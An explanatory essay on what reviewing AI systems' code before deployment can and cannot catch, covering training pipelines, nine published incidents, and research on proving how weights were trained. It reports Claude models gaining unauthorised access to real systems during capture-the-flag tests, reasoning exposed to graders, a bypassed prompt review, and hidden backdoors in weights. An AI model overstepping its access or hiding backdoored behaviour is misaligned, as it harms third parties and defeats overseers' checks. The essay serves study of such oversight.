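# Checking the Code of AI Systems Before Deployment

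## What is the code of an AI system, and what does checking it mean?

An AI system such as ChatGPT consists of source code and weights. Source code is the instructions that programmers, and now AI tools, write in a form people can read. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine most of its behaviour. Checking the code before deployment means that people examine the source code, using any tools that help, before the developer releases the system. For a payroll program, this check covers almost the whole product, because the program does little beyond following its written instructions. In an AI system, the code produces the weights, runs them and limits what their output can reach, so checking the code covers everything around the weights but the weights themselves only indirectly.

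### The parts, in the order they act

Before training a language model, production systems remove duplicates from the text, filter it for quality and mix the sources in chosen proportions, according to Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a February 2026 essay that explains a complete language model in 200 lines of code. A tokenizer then cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each one a number. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the programs that do this. A person can also read any page of the data, but not all of it. Production models train on trillions of tokens, and reading just one trillion at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take more than 5,000 years.

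Training code feeds tokens to the model, measures how badly it predicts the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly. The resulting model completes documents but is not yet a chatbot. To make it one, developers continue training with the same algorithm on curated conversations instead of web pages. They then collect the model's own answers, score them, and train the model on the scores. The program or model that scores the answers is the grader, and the simulated setting in which the model attempts its tasks, such as a folder of files with a bug to fix, is the training environment. People can read the code of both. If the grader only compares an answer with a stored number, that code is a few lines long and shows exactly how answers are scored. If the grader is itself a model, people can read its instructions, but its scores also depend on weights, which can't be read like code.

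The weights are stored as numbers in a file that people can open. Researchers have tools for working out what some of those numbers do. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call scaling up a thorough analysis of this kind an open challenge.

Several layers of ordinary software stand between the weights and the user. Serving code loads the weights onto machines, groups requests and often rounds the weights to save memory. The harness gives the model its instructions, tools and permissions, such as whether it may search the web, run a command or spend money. The configuration contains the settings, including the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first word, and changing it can alter the system's behaviour without changing any program. Karpathy's program has a simple example, a number named temperature. The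 program divides the model's scores by this number before picking the next letter, so lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 makes the program pick the most likely letters more often.

Safety filters check a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Some filters are rules that anyone can read, while others are smaller models with their own weights. An outsider cannot easily distinguish the filters from the model. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

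Nearly all of these parts use outside libraries, code that other people wrote and maintain. PyTorch handles the arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. The transformers library, which the company Hugging Face maintains, defines several hundred kinds of model. These libraries contain a great deal of code, all of which anyone can read.

### One program, two models

Karpathy's program learns to invent first names, and its training loop is short enough to follow in words. The data file holds about 32,000 names, one per line. The program collects the distinct characters in the file, which are the 26 lowercase letters, and adds a marker for the start and end of a name, for 27 tokens in all. It creates 4,192 weights and fills them with small random numbers. Then it goes through the same steps 1,000 times. It takes a name, say "emma", and at each position the model computes a probability for each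 of the 27 tokens that could come next. From these the program computes the loss, which is the average over all positions of

−log *p*(correct next token).

The loss is zero for perfect predictions and grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. The program then works backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight were increased slightly. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

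An untrained model gives all 27 tokens roughly the same probability, so its loss is about log 27, or 3.3. Karpathy's training run reduced the loss to about 2.37, which means the probability the model gave the right token rose from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11 (as a geometric average). That was enough for the model to produce "kamon", "vialan" and "anna".

Only a web address, a printed heading and some comments in the 200 lines concern names. Someone who swaps in a list of cities gets a model that invents cities, and Karpathy notes that the rest of the code can stay the same. In fact, none of the code has to change, because the program downloads the names only if its folder has no file named input.txt. If someone puts a different input.txt there first, the same program trains a different model. The number of weights can also differ, because each additional distinct character in the data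 adds 32 of them. A reviewer who approved the program for names has therefore also approved it for the other file without seeing that file.

The same holds at a larger scale. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a full chatbot pipeline, from the tokenizer to a web page for talking to the result, in 8,304 lines of code across 44 files. It trained a model with 1.9 billion weights, or about 230,000 per line of code. A developer can move from the cheapest version, which costs about $100 in computing, to one on the level of the 2019 model GPT-2 by changing three settings in a launch script: how much data to fetch, how many layers the model has, and how much of the data to process at once. Someone who read the programs but not the launch script would not know which of these models the developer had built.

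### How much code there is

*microgpt* uses no outside libraries for the model itself, which is why it fits in 200 lines. *nanochat* runs on PyTorch, and the file that fixes the exact versions of its outside packages is 2,004 lines long. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* puts PyTorch 2.12.0 at 834,319 lines of C and C++, or 920,576 with the code for graphics processors. OpenNN makes a competing library and has an interest in making PyTorch look large, but it does state its method. The count leaves out tests, third-party code and PyTorch's entire Python layer, so the true total is higher. Karpathy's 8,304 lines therefore depend on at least a hundred times as much code by other people.

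The transformers library is similar in size. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) reports one million lines of Python for more than 400 model architectures. That figure overstates how much anyone has to read, because some code is deliberately repeated. One short function appears in more than 70 files because the maintainers want people to be able to understand each model by reading a single file from top to bottom. To keep the repetition manageable, they changed how people add a model. The contributor writes a short file that names what the new model borrows from older ones and what it changes, and a tool expands this into the full version. Model files had been growing by about 362 lines a day. After the change, growth fell to about 25 lines a day, counting only the short files.

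This is a sensible way to reduce the work of review, but it relies on the tool that expands the file. Maintainers review the short file while the computer runs the expanded one, so their approval is reliable only if the tool works correctly. The tests, at least, run on the expanded version. The library also offers several implementations of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and a configuration file that users download with the model determines which one runs. A reader needs that file too to know what code will execute.

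Large codebases also keep changing. ecosyste.ms, a service that compiles statistics on open-source projects, counted 17,009 commits (recorded changes) to PyTorch from 1,352 contributors in the year to June 2026, or about 47 a day. An audit of PyTorch covers only one version, and its findings start to go out of date within a day.

### The words for checking

A hypothetical one-character bug in *microgpt* shows how the methods of checking differ. When a quantity influences the loss along several paths, its gradient is the sum of the contributions from each path, and the program adds them up with the operator `+=`. If a programmer typed `=` instead, each new contribution would overwrite the previous one. The program would still run and print a loss at every step. But on Karpathy's worked example, L = *ab* + *a* with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, it would compute 3 for the gradient of *a* instead of the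 correct value, *b* + 1 = 4.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the codebase. The author submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague reads the lines that differ, comments, and approves or declines. A reviewer who remembers the calculus could spot the missing plus sign, but one in a hurry could easily read past it. Inspection is a more formal kind of reading. Each member of a group prepares alone, then the group reads the code together in assigned roles and records the defects.

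Static analysis is automatic examination of code without running it. A general-purpose tool would most likely not flag the `=`, since it is legal Python. Static analysis tools do better when someone has written down specific rules for them to check. Hugging Face's *mlinter* enforces about 15 such rules on the model files in transformers. One requires a model's class to point to the configuration class of the same model. Before the tool existed, reviewers had to remember these rules, and violations typically took hours to find, even though the fix was only one line.

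Testing means running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the result with the expected one. Karpathy repeats the worked example in PyTorch, and both programs give 4 for *a* and 2 for *b*. With the faulty `=`, this test fails. A test on *ab* alone would still pass because *a* affects the result along only one path there. Tests find only the faults that their inputs expose. For AI systems, "testing" can also mean putting exam questions to a finished model or trying to provoke it into harmful answers, which causes confusion. Such tests examine the behaviour of the weights and give little evidence about whether the programs are correct. *nanochat*'s report card scores the model on seven measures, but Karpathy admits that he has not put much work into tests of the code.

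A code audit examines a whole codebase, or a defined part of it, against stated criteria, and is usually done by people who did not write the code. Independent verification and validation goes further. A separate organisation checks that the software meets its specification (verification) and that the specification meets the need (validation). The missing plus sign is a matter for verification, since the rules of calculus specify exactly what the program should compute. Whether a model that predicts the letters of first names is useful to anyone is a matter for validation, which the model can fail even if its code is flawless. A chatbot's specification is hard to write because nobody can define a good answer with nearly the precision of calculus.

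### Who checks, and when

People use "checking the code" to mean at least three activities, so a company can truthfully claim to have done one while its audience thinks it did another.

Inside a company or an open-source project, colleagues who know the context review each change before it goes into the codebase, looking at the difference between the old and new versions. According to Hugging Face, a merged pull request in its transformers library means that the team found the contribution worthwhile and its design in line with the library's written principles. Colleagues can review every line this way without anyone ever considering the code as a whole.

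An outside audit examines the codebase, or a defined part of it, as it stands on a given date. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires under a contract that sets the scope, from third-party auditors such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, are a further group. Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access covers the weights and inner workings, and outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor could therefore have all of a model's weights without having seen any of the code that trained it. As of early 2024, publicly known external audits of proprietary or unreleased systems had involved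 queries and limited documentation.

Researchers disagree about whether auditors need the code. Casper and colleagues argue that having it saves auditors from rebuilding setups that developers spent weeks or months tuning, and that background information of this kind lets them trace a problem to the decision that caused it. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the necessary minimum and full access to the training pipeline often unnecessary. They argue that evidence from queries is certain to come from the system under test, and that one procedure can work for many systems with different internals. But they also grant that queries cannot determine whether the developers followed good practice. This limitation is important for checking code, because queries cannot establish whether anyone reviewed the grader or tested the filter after the last change.

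Regulators and courts examine a system in response to a legal duty, a suspicion or a dispute, and they may be able to compel disclosure. They want to know whether someone broke the law or owes damages. Much of this work is what Cen and Alur call retrospective, meaning that it evaluates what a system has already done. A regulator can also act before release where a statute allows it.

Checking code differs from human supervision of a running system, which is mainly what the EU's AI Act means by the "human oversight" it requires for high-risk systems. A supervisor watches outputs, approves actions or stops the system, usually without seeing any code. For example, an employee might supervise an AI agent by confirming each payment it proposes. The employee depends on an engineer to read the harness code and make sure that no payment can bypass this step, because a payment that did would never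 appear on the employee's screen.

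## Which faults in AI systems could a code check have caught?

OpenAI, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and xAI (Elon Musk's company, maker of the chatbot Grok) have published accounts of at least nine faults in the code or configuration of their AI systems. In three cases the fault was, or probably was, visible in the text of a change. In a fourth the change was just as easy to read, but somebody bypassed the review. The other five involved components that worked badly together, and a reader checking any one component could easily have approved it. Reading alone would therefore have caught about four of the nine, two of them fairly clearly.

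### Faults visible in the text of a change

In 2019 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best, and a second model learned from their choices to score new text. That score is the reward. A model that chases reward alone tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the training code also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2's way of writing. Training was meant to increase

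*r* − *βK*,

where *r* is the reward, *K* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original's (the KL divergence), and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

The fault was introduced by a refactor, a change that reorganises code and should leave its behaviour alone. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the refactor flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for departing from normal English. OpenAI does not print the faulty line, but its description is consistent with two sign changes to *r* − *βK*, where *r* is the reward and *βK* is the penalty. Reversing the whole expression gives −*r* + *βK*, which rewards the model for abandoning normal English. Reversing the penalty term again gives −*r* − *βK*, which rewards it for writing the worst-rated text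 it can in normal English. OpenAI had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

A competent reader could have caught this, because the standard for a refactor is unusually clear. The new code should compute exactly what the old code computed. The fault was still easy to miss, since the penalty still discouraged gibberish and a reader might have checked only that. A more dependable check would have been a test that gives the code a cheerful continuation and a grim one with the same *K* and confirms that the cheerful one scores higher.

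Two training errors at Anthropic probably belong in this group too. Claude models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and many safety researchers want developers to keep that reasoning away from the grader. If the score depends on the reasoning, training rewards reasoning that looks good, and people who later read it for signs of misbehaviour can trust it less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that the reward code had received the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, as recounted in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly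 near the end of training.

A few lines of the training code assemble the text that goes to the grader and determine whether it includes the model's reasoning. A reviewer who found those lines and knew the rule could probably have seen whether they broke it, though the code is not public, so this can't be confirmed. The reviewer would also have needed a settled rule to check against, which a reviewer of an earlier model, Opus 4, may not have had. That model's reasoning was exposed as well, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes this to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid it.

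Redwood Research suggests reading the grader's actual inputs instead of the code, and thinks that 100 random samples would likely have exposed the 8% error. If a fraction *p* of the inputs is faulty and someone reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty input is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 8% error and 100 samples, that is over 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance is at most 1%, and the reader would need about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. Reading the code avoids this problem if the reader covers the faulty branch, because a branch that runs once in 10,000 episodes is as visible in the code as one that runs every time.

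An automatic test could cover far more episodes than either kind of reading. Redwood Research proposes altering only the reasoning in a recorded episode and seeing whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood Research is an outsider and labels these estimates as speculation, along with its suggestion that the error occurred because many groups were writing training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

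### A review that somebody bypassed

At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

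Chatbot instructions are written in ordinary language, so a colleague would have needed no special skill to see what was wrong with this one. xAI had a code review process for changes to the instructions, but admitted in its statement that this change circumvented it. The technical weakness was evidently that an edited instruction could reach the running chatbot without approval, and a review requirement does little if the deployment software accepts unreviewed changes.

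xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. It also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invited the public to comment on every change. Within two months another incident showed a gap in that arrangement.

### Faults visible only when components run together

On the evening of July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that handles posts before they reach Grok, without changing the language model. The update caused outdated code to add old instructions to the ones Grok normally received, and Grok posted replies with Nazi references, in some cases without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours.

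xAI's engineers had to run experiments to find out which of the added lines were responsible. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced their findings. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, which might have worried a careful reviewer. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its answer. That sounds like advice to any polite assistant, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to reinforce the hate speech. To prevent the incident by reading, a reviewer would have had to follow the update into the outdated code, notice that the old lines would come back, and then predict their effect on hostile threads.

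The public could not have caught this fault. Willison searched the history of xAI's published instructions for the line about offending people and did not find it. He advised xAI to update the published copy automatically whenever new instructions go live.

Anthropic's best-documented faults also fall in this group. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the serving code and its configuration.

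The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming feature that would let users submit very long texts. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across machines, which sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the mistake affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another.

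A reviewer of the August 29 change would most likely have approved it, because the harm depended on an error that had already been in place for 24 days. It is harder to say whether a reviewer could have caught the original error, because Anthropic describes it without showing the code. The error was in the routing logic, which people can read, and someone who compared that logic with the list of servers might have noticed the mismatch.

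The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. With this setting, an optimisation for speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. A reviewer could easily have read the setting, but would have needed to know how the optimisation behaved on TPUs to see that the setting was wrong.

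The third bug is the clearest example of how a careful reviewer can approve a harmful change. To choose the next token, the serving code keeps the most likely candidates and picks one at random. In December 2024 engineers found that on TPUs the code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, may carry out some steps in 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4005 round to the same number in the 16-bit format, but in 32 bits the second is larger. Two steps that should identify the same token as most likely can therefore identify different ones, and the most likely token can be dropped.

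In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in an operation that quickly approximates which tokens are most likely. That operation returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles at once). The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

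The fault was in the compiler, not in the lines that the rewrite changed. A reviewer would have seen a sound fix and the removal of a patch that the fix seemed to make unnecessary. Even running the code on a laptop would have produced correct results.

Anthropic's usual pre-release checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. These checks missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The symptoms also varied by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could open, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. In response, Anthropic announced more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the live system and better debugging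 tools. It did not announce more code review, which suggests that the engineers who knew these bugs best did not expect reading the code to catch future ones.

The last case is a configuration mistake in test environments. Anthropic uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model attacks practice targets, to measure how well its models can break into computer systems. The environments should have been sealed off, PBS reported, and the models were told that they had no internet access. But the mistake left some environments, which a third party provided, connected to the internet. As a result, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that normally accompany its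 released models, so isolating the network mattered more.

The earliest incident dates from April 2026. Anthropic began reading the transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a similarாincident, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found all three incidents. The fault had lasted about three months. A reviewer with both the instructions and the network settings might have noticed that they contradicted each other, but the environments came from outside the company. A short script could have caught the fault without a reviewer, by trying to reach an outside address before each exercise and cancelling the run if it got a response.

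### How much the count can show

For most of these faults, a short test would probably have exposed the problem. The table lists these tests next to the verdict on whether reading the code would have caught the fault. Redwood Research proposed the tests for the reasoning errors, and Anthropic added the one for stray characters after the fact.

| Fault | Would reading have caught it? | A test aimed at it |
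|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in GPT-2 training, 2019 | Yes | Check that cheerful text outscores grim text |
| Reasoning sent to the grader, 8% of episodes | Probably | Alter the reasoning and see whether the score changes |
| Reasoning sent to the grader, under 0.01% of samples | Probably | The same, on a very large number of episodes |
| Change to Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Yes, but somebody bypassed the review | Block any change that lacks an approval |
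| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Unclear | Compare each request's length with its server type |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Unlikely | Look for unexpected characters in the output |
| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | No | Compare fast and exact results at many batch sizes |
| Old instructions added to Grok's, July 2025 | Unlikely | Compare the instructions sent with those approved |
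| Internet access in test environments | Unclear | Try to reach an outside address |

Reading the code would clearly have caught the fault in two of the nine cases (22%) and probably in two more, which brings the share to 44%. If it would also have caught the fault in both unclear cases, the share would be two-thirds. With only nine cases, one different judgement changes the share by 11 percentage points.

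Hindsight inflates these figures. A reversed sign is obvious to someone who already knows that a sign is wrong, but reviewers miss some of the visible faults in the changes they read. The tests, too, are easy to think of once the fault is known. Selection lowers the figures, because published incidents leave out the faults that reviewers caught before release. Six of the nine faults come from Anthropic, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its mistakes.

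The sample probably also contains too few faults that users can't notice. Users complained about Thai words and Nazi references within days or hours, but no user could have noticed that a grader was receiving a model's reasoning, an error that affected three models. Without complaints to prompt an investigation, developers depend much more on someone reading the code or writing a test for the specific mistake.

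## What can reading the code not show?

All nine of those faults lay in code or configuration, so a reader had something to find. But people often want to know whether a chatbot will flatter its users, invent court cases or help a stranger make a weapon, and the answers depend mostly on the weights. Someone could read every line of the training code, find no mistake and still not know. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that when a system learns from data, its source code shows how it learns but not the rule it learned.

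### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

To check ordinary software, engineers look for invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. A bank might require, for example, that no transfer takes an account below its limit. Kroll and colleagues define a program's specification as the set of invariants it should have, and a reviewer can compare each line of code with it. The rules of calculus provide such a specification for training code, but the weights have none. The developer wrote down how to score answers, not which answer to give to every question a user might ask, so a reviewer who suspects a particular weight has nothing to compare it with. Aviation's rules for tracing every piece of code to a written requirement therefore can't be applied to the weights.

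The code alone doesn't determine which model training produces. Cen and Alur point out that models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Models trained by the same procedure can also behave differently. The result also depends on things like the random numbers used as the initial weights. A reader who had the code, the data, the settings and those random numbers could in principle work out the final weights, but only by running the training. The result would be a file of numbers, and the reader would still need to find out what the model does.

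Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in its weights that no feasible amount of testing would find.

### The same code with different data

Casper and colleagues report that researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Reading the code that loaded those datasets would not have revealed it. A reviewer can learn from a filter's code what it should remove, but has to look at the data to see what got through.

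A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that someone can plant one with only a few data points. Reading the training code would not reveal it, because the code would be the same with or without those data points.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. For example, if a company's managers used to turn down qualified women, a model trained on their hiring decisions may learn to do the same, even if the code has no errors.

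### Code that may not be the code that ran

Even a reader who cares only about the programs needs to know that the developer used the ones disclosed. Kroll and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. The same line of code can behave very differently with another version of an outside library. Logs of what a program did are ordinary files that someone can rewrite. Disclosed code can also be obsolete by the time anyone analyses it. A mismatch isn't necessarily dishonest. In July 2025, for example, xAI's published instructions for Grok did not match the live ones.

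A dishonest developer could also show an inspector genuine code while hiding some of its training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, describes a developer that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's data. Such a developer could show the inspector the real code and data for the second stage only. A developer could also train many models from different random starting numbers, release the one it likes best and present that run as the only one.

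### Connecting code to a deployed model

Engineers have a good solution to this problem for ordinary programs. A build turns source code into the file a computer runs, and it is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then build the program independently and check that the result matches the file in use. They can do this by comparing the files' hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from each file that change if even one bit of the file changes. When outsiders can't repeat the build, the developer's build system can record the hashes of the source, the tools and the finished file, and sign the record with a secret key. Outsiders then have to trust whoever controls that system and its key.

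A developer can use both methods for the harness, the serving code and any filters written as rules. For the weights, a signature can prove that the file on the server is the one the developer approved, but not what training produced it.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed one way to close the gap, which is to treat training as a build that takes in code, data, settings and starting weights and produces trained weights. The developer hashes everything that defines the training, combines the hashes in a tree to get a single hash, and signs it. A verifier checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the training and checks whether it produces the same weights. The drawbacks are that the scheme assumes repeating the training gives the same result and requires the verifier to pay for a second training run.

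Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the second difficulty. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls such a record the training transcript. The verifier repeats the training between two saved points and rejects the proof if the new weights are too far from the saved ones. Some difference is allowed because the weights won't be identical.

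Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, widened the aim to proof-of-training-data, their term for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits to a random seed, the number that determines all the later random choices, and so can't quietly pick a convenient one afterwards. Another method relies on models temporarily fitting recent examples too well. If the developer used a certain batch just before saving the weights, the saved model should do unusually well on it. Their checks caught every attack then known from the work on proof-of-learning. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a good fit to the declared data doesn't rule out the use of undeclared data as well.

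All these checks also require someone to see the transcript. The two 2023 papers on data trusts and on monitoring large training runs predict that developers will resist this, because the transcript contains the weights and other commercial secrets. Encrypting the weights doesn't help if the verifier has to decrypt them to run the check.

### Why the same training gives different weights

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because the computer rounds after each operation. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format, using the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But adding the last two first should give −65503, which this format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65504 and the total is 0.

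Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips do it in different orders. Badash and colleagues had two NVIDIA chips compute

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001.

The A100 GPU gave 0.0020 and the L40S gave 0. Over a long training run, such differences can accumulate into different weights. An honest developer and an honest verifier may therefore disagree, but if the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer could hide something in them.

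Three projects from 2026 try to remove or avoid this problem. Badash and colleagues leave the training as it is and imitate the chip. They fed specially designed numbers to NVIDIA chips to work out the order in which each type adds, how it rounds and how much precision it keeps in intermediate results. Their program then repeats the chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' bit for bit in all their tests, which covered three generations of chips. This method adds almost no burden for the developer, but the verifier still has to redo all the arithmetic on a processor much less suited to it, and also needs exact versions of the remaining steps of training.

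Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn changed the training instead. They wrote versions of the basic operations that add in a fixed order and round the same way on every supported machine, and they kept the order of the data the same regardless of the number of chips. They used this setup to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, the weights after every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so anyone can replay a step on a home computer and see whether the result matches exactly.

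This precision made training about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software, and the model was trained on a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, so it scores worse on benchmarks. The training run had roughly 85,000 steps and took 48 chips about four weeks. At the speeds the paper reports, replaying it on one such chip would take about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half years in total. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. But if a developer tampered with a single step, volunteers who had checked half the steps would have only a 50% chance of finding it.

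Liu and Sharma accept a small chance of missing something in return for much less computation. During training, their software adds a signed entry to a record at every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also replays a random sample of updates, 1% in their tests. This slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by a factor of at most 1.19. They report a near-certain chance of detecting data tampering on the scale that earlier research found harmful.

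In those tests, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 95% for 300 updates but only 1% for one. This calculation doesn't show whether a developer could plant anything lasting in so few updates. The practical version also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't forge or alter that program.

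In theory, zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such trust, because they let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow for training, and the speed they quote for one such system is for a model with just 10 million weights.

By September 2026, researchers could connect code and data to weights for models with one or two billion weights, if the developer had planned for it from the start. Leading models are far larger. Open-1B's audit covers the first stage of training, on documents, but not the later training with graders.

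Even success at full scale would not answer the first objection. An auditor who has verified every token of the training data still does not know what the model learned from it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit lets people be certain which biases may be present in the model.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Computers make official and commercial decisions, such as whom to audit for tax or whom to give a visa. Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing the source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to make these decisions accountable. Many legal scholars had wanted disclosure for this purpose.

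Reading code is also a weak way to predict what a program will do. The Heartbleed bug, which endangered most internet users, sat for two years in code that anyone could read. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether programs have a given property of behaviour. Reading the code also doesn't show how people run the program. The United States, for example, gives out some visas by lottery. If the government published a flawless program for drawing the winners, an official could still rerun it until a friend won. Nobody could detect this from the code or the result, because an honest draw could also have picked the friend.

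Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary when designers build other evidence into a system. An agency can commit to a rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, for instance by publishing a hash of it. The agency can later prove that it applied that rule, even if the rule stays secret. A tax agency could use this method to show that it treated everyone alike, without teaching tax cheats what to avoid. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, which requires that the same rule decides every case, that the rule was fixed in advance, that others can reproduce each decision, and that no interested party controls the random numbers.

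"Accountable Algorithms" also says that a consistently applied rule can be a bad one, and Kim's reply makes the same point about discrimination. For a chatbot, procedural regularity would mean that everyone gets the same model with the same approved instructions. That would have helped the users whose Claude requests went to the wrong servers, but it would not have told them whether the model was honest.

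The argument works better against publishing code than against having experts check it before release. Gaming, privacy and trade secrets are reasons to keep code from the public, but a reviewer bound to secrecy can still read it. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend combining reading with testing. If a reader can show that a program treats a whole class of inputs the same way, one test covers the class.

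### What each kind of access adds

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They argue that auditors should be able to do much more than query a system, but most of their argument concerns access to its weights.

An auditor with the weights can compute how each small change to an input affects the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. The auditor can also train the model a little further. Safety training sometimes only suppresses a harmful ability that a few new examples can bring back, and no list of questions to the original model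 would reveal this.

The auditor also knows which biases to test for if the documents show that a narrow group of people rated the model's answers. If the developer claims to have fixed a flaw, the auditor can compare the weights from before and after. Results of internal tests let the auditor concentrate on what the developer has not tried. In nearly all of these examples, the auditor uses the code and documents to design a better test of the model, and Casper and colleagues rarely present reading the code as a substitute for testing.

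Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's structure and the trained model. They find that only access to the trained model avoids the problem that the same data, procedure and structure can produce many different models. They therefore settle on queries, the weakest form of access to the trained model, as the minimum. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, while an auditor with the weights could also inspect every part. Queries also have an advantage over audits of human decisions, because managers who know they are being tested for discrimination can hide their preferences, whereas a model will answer as it would in practice.

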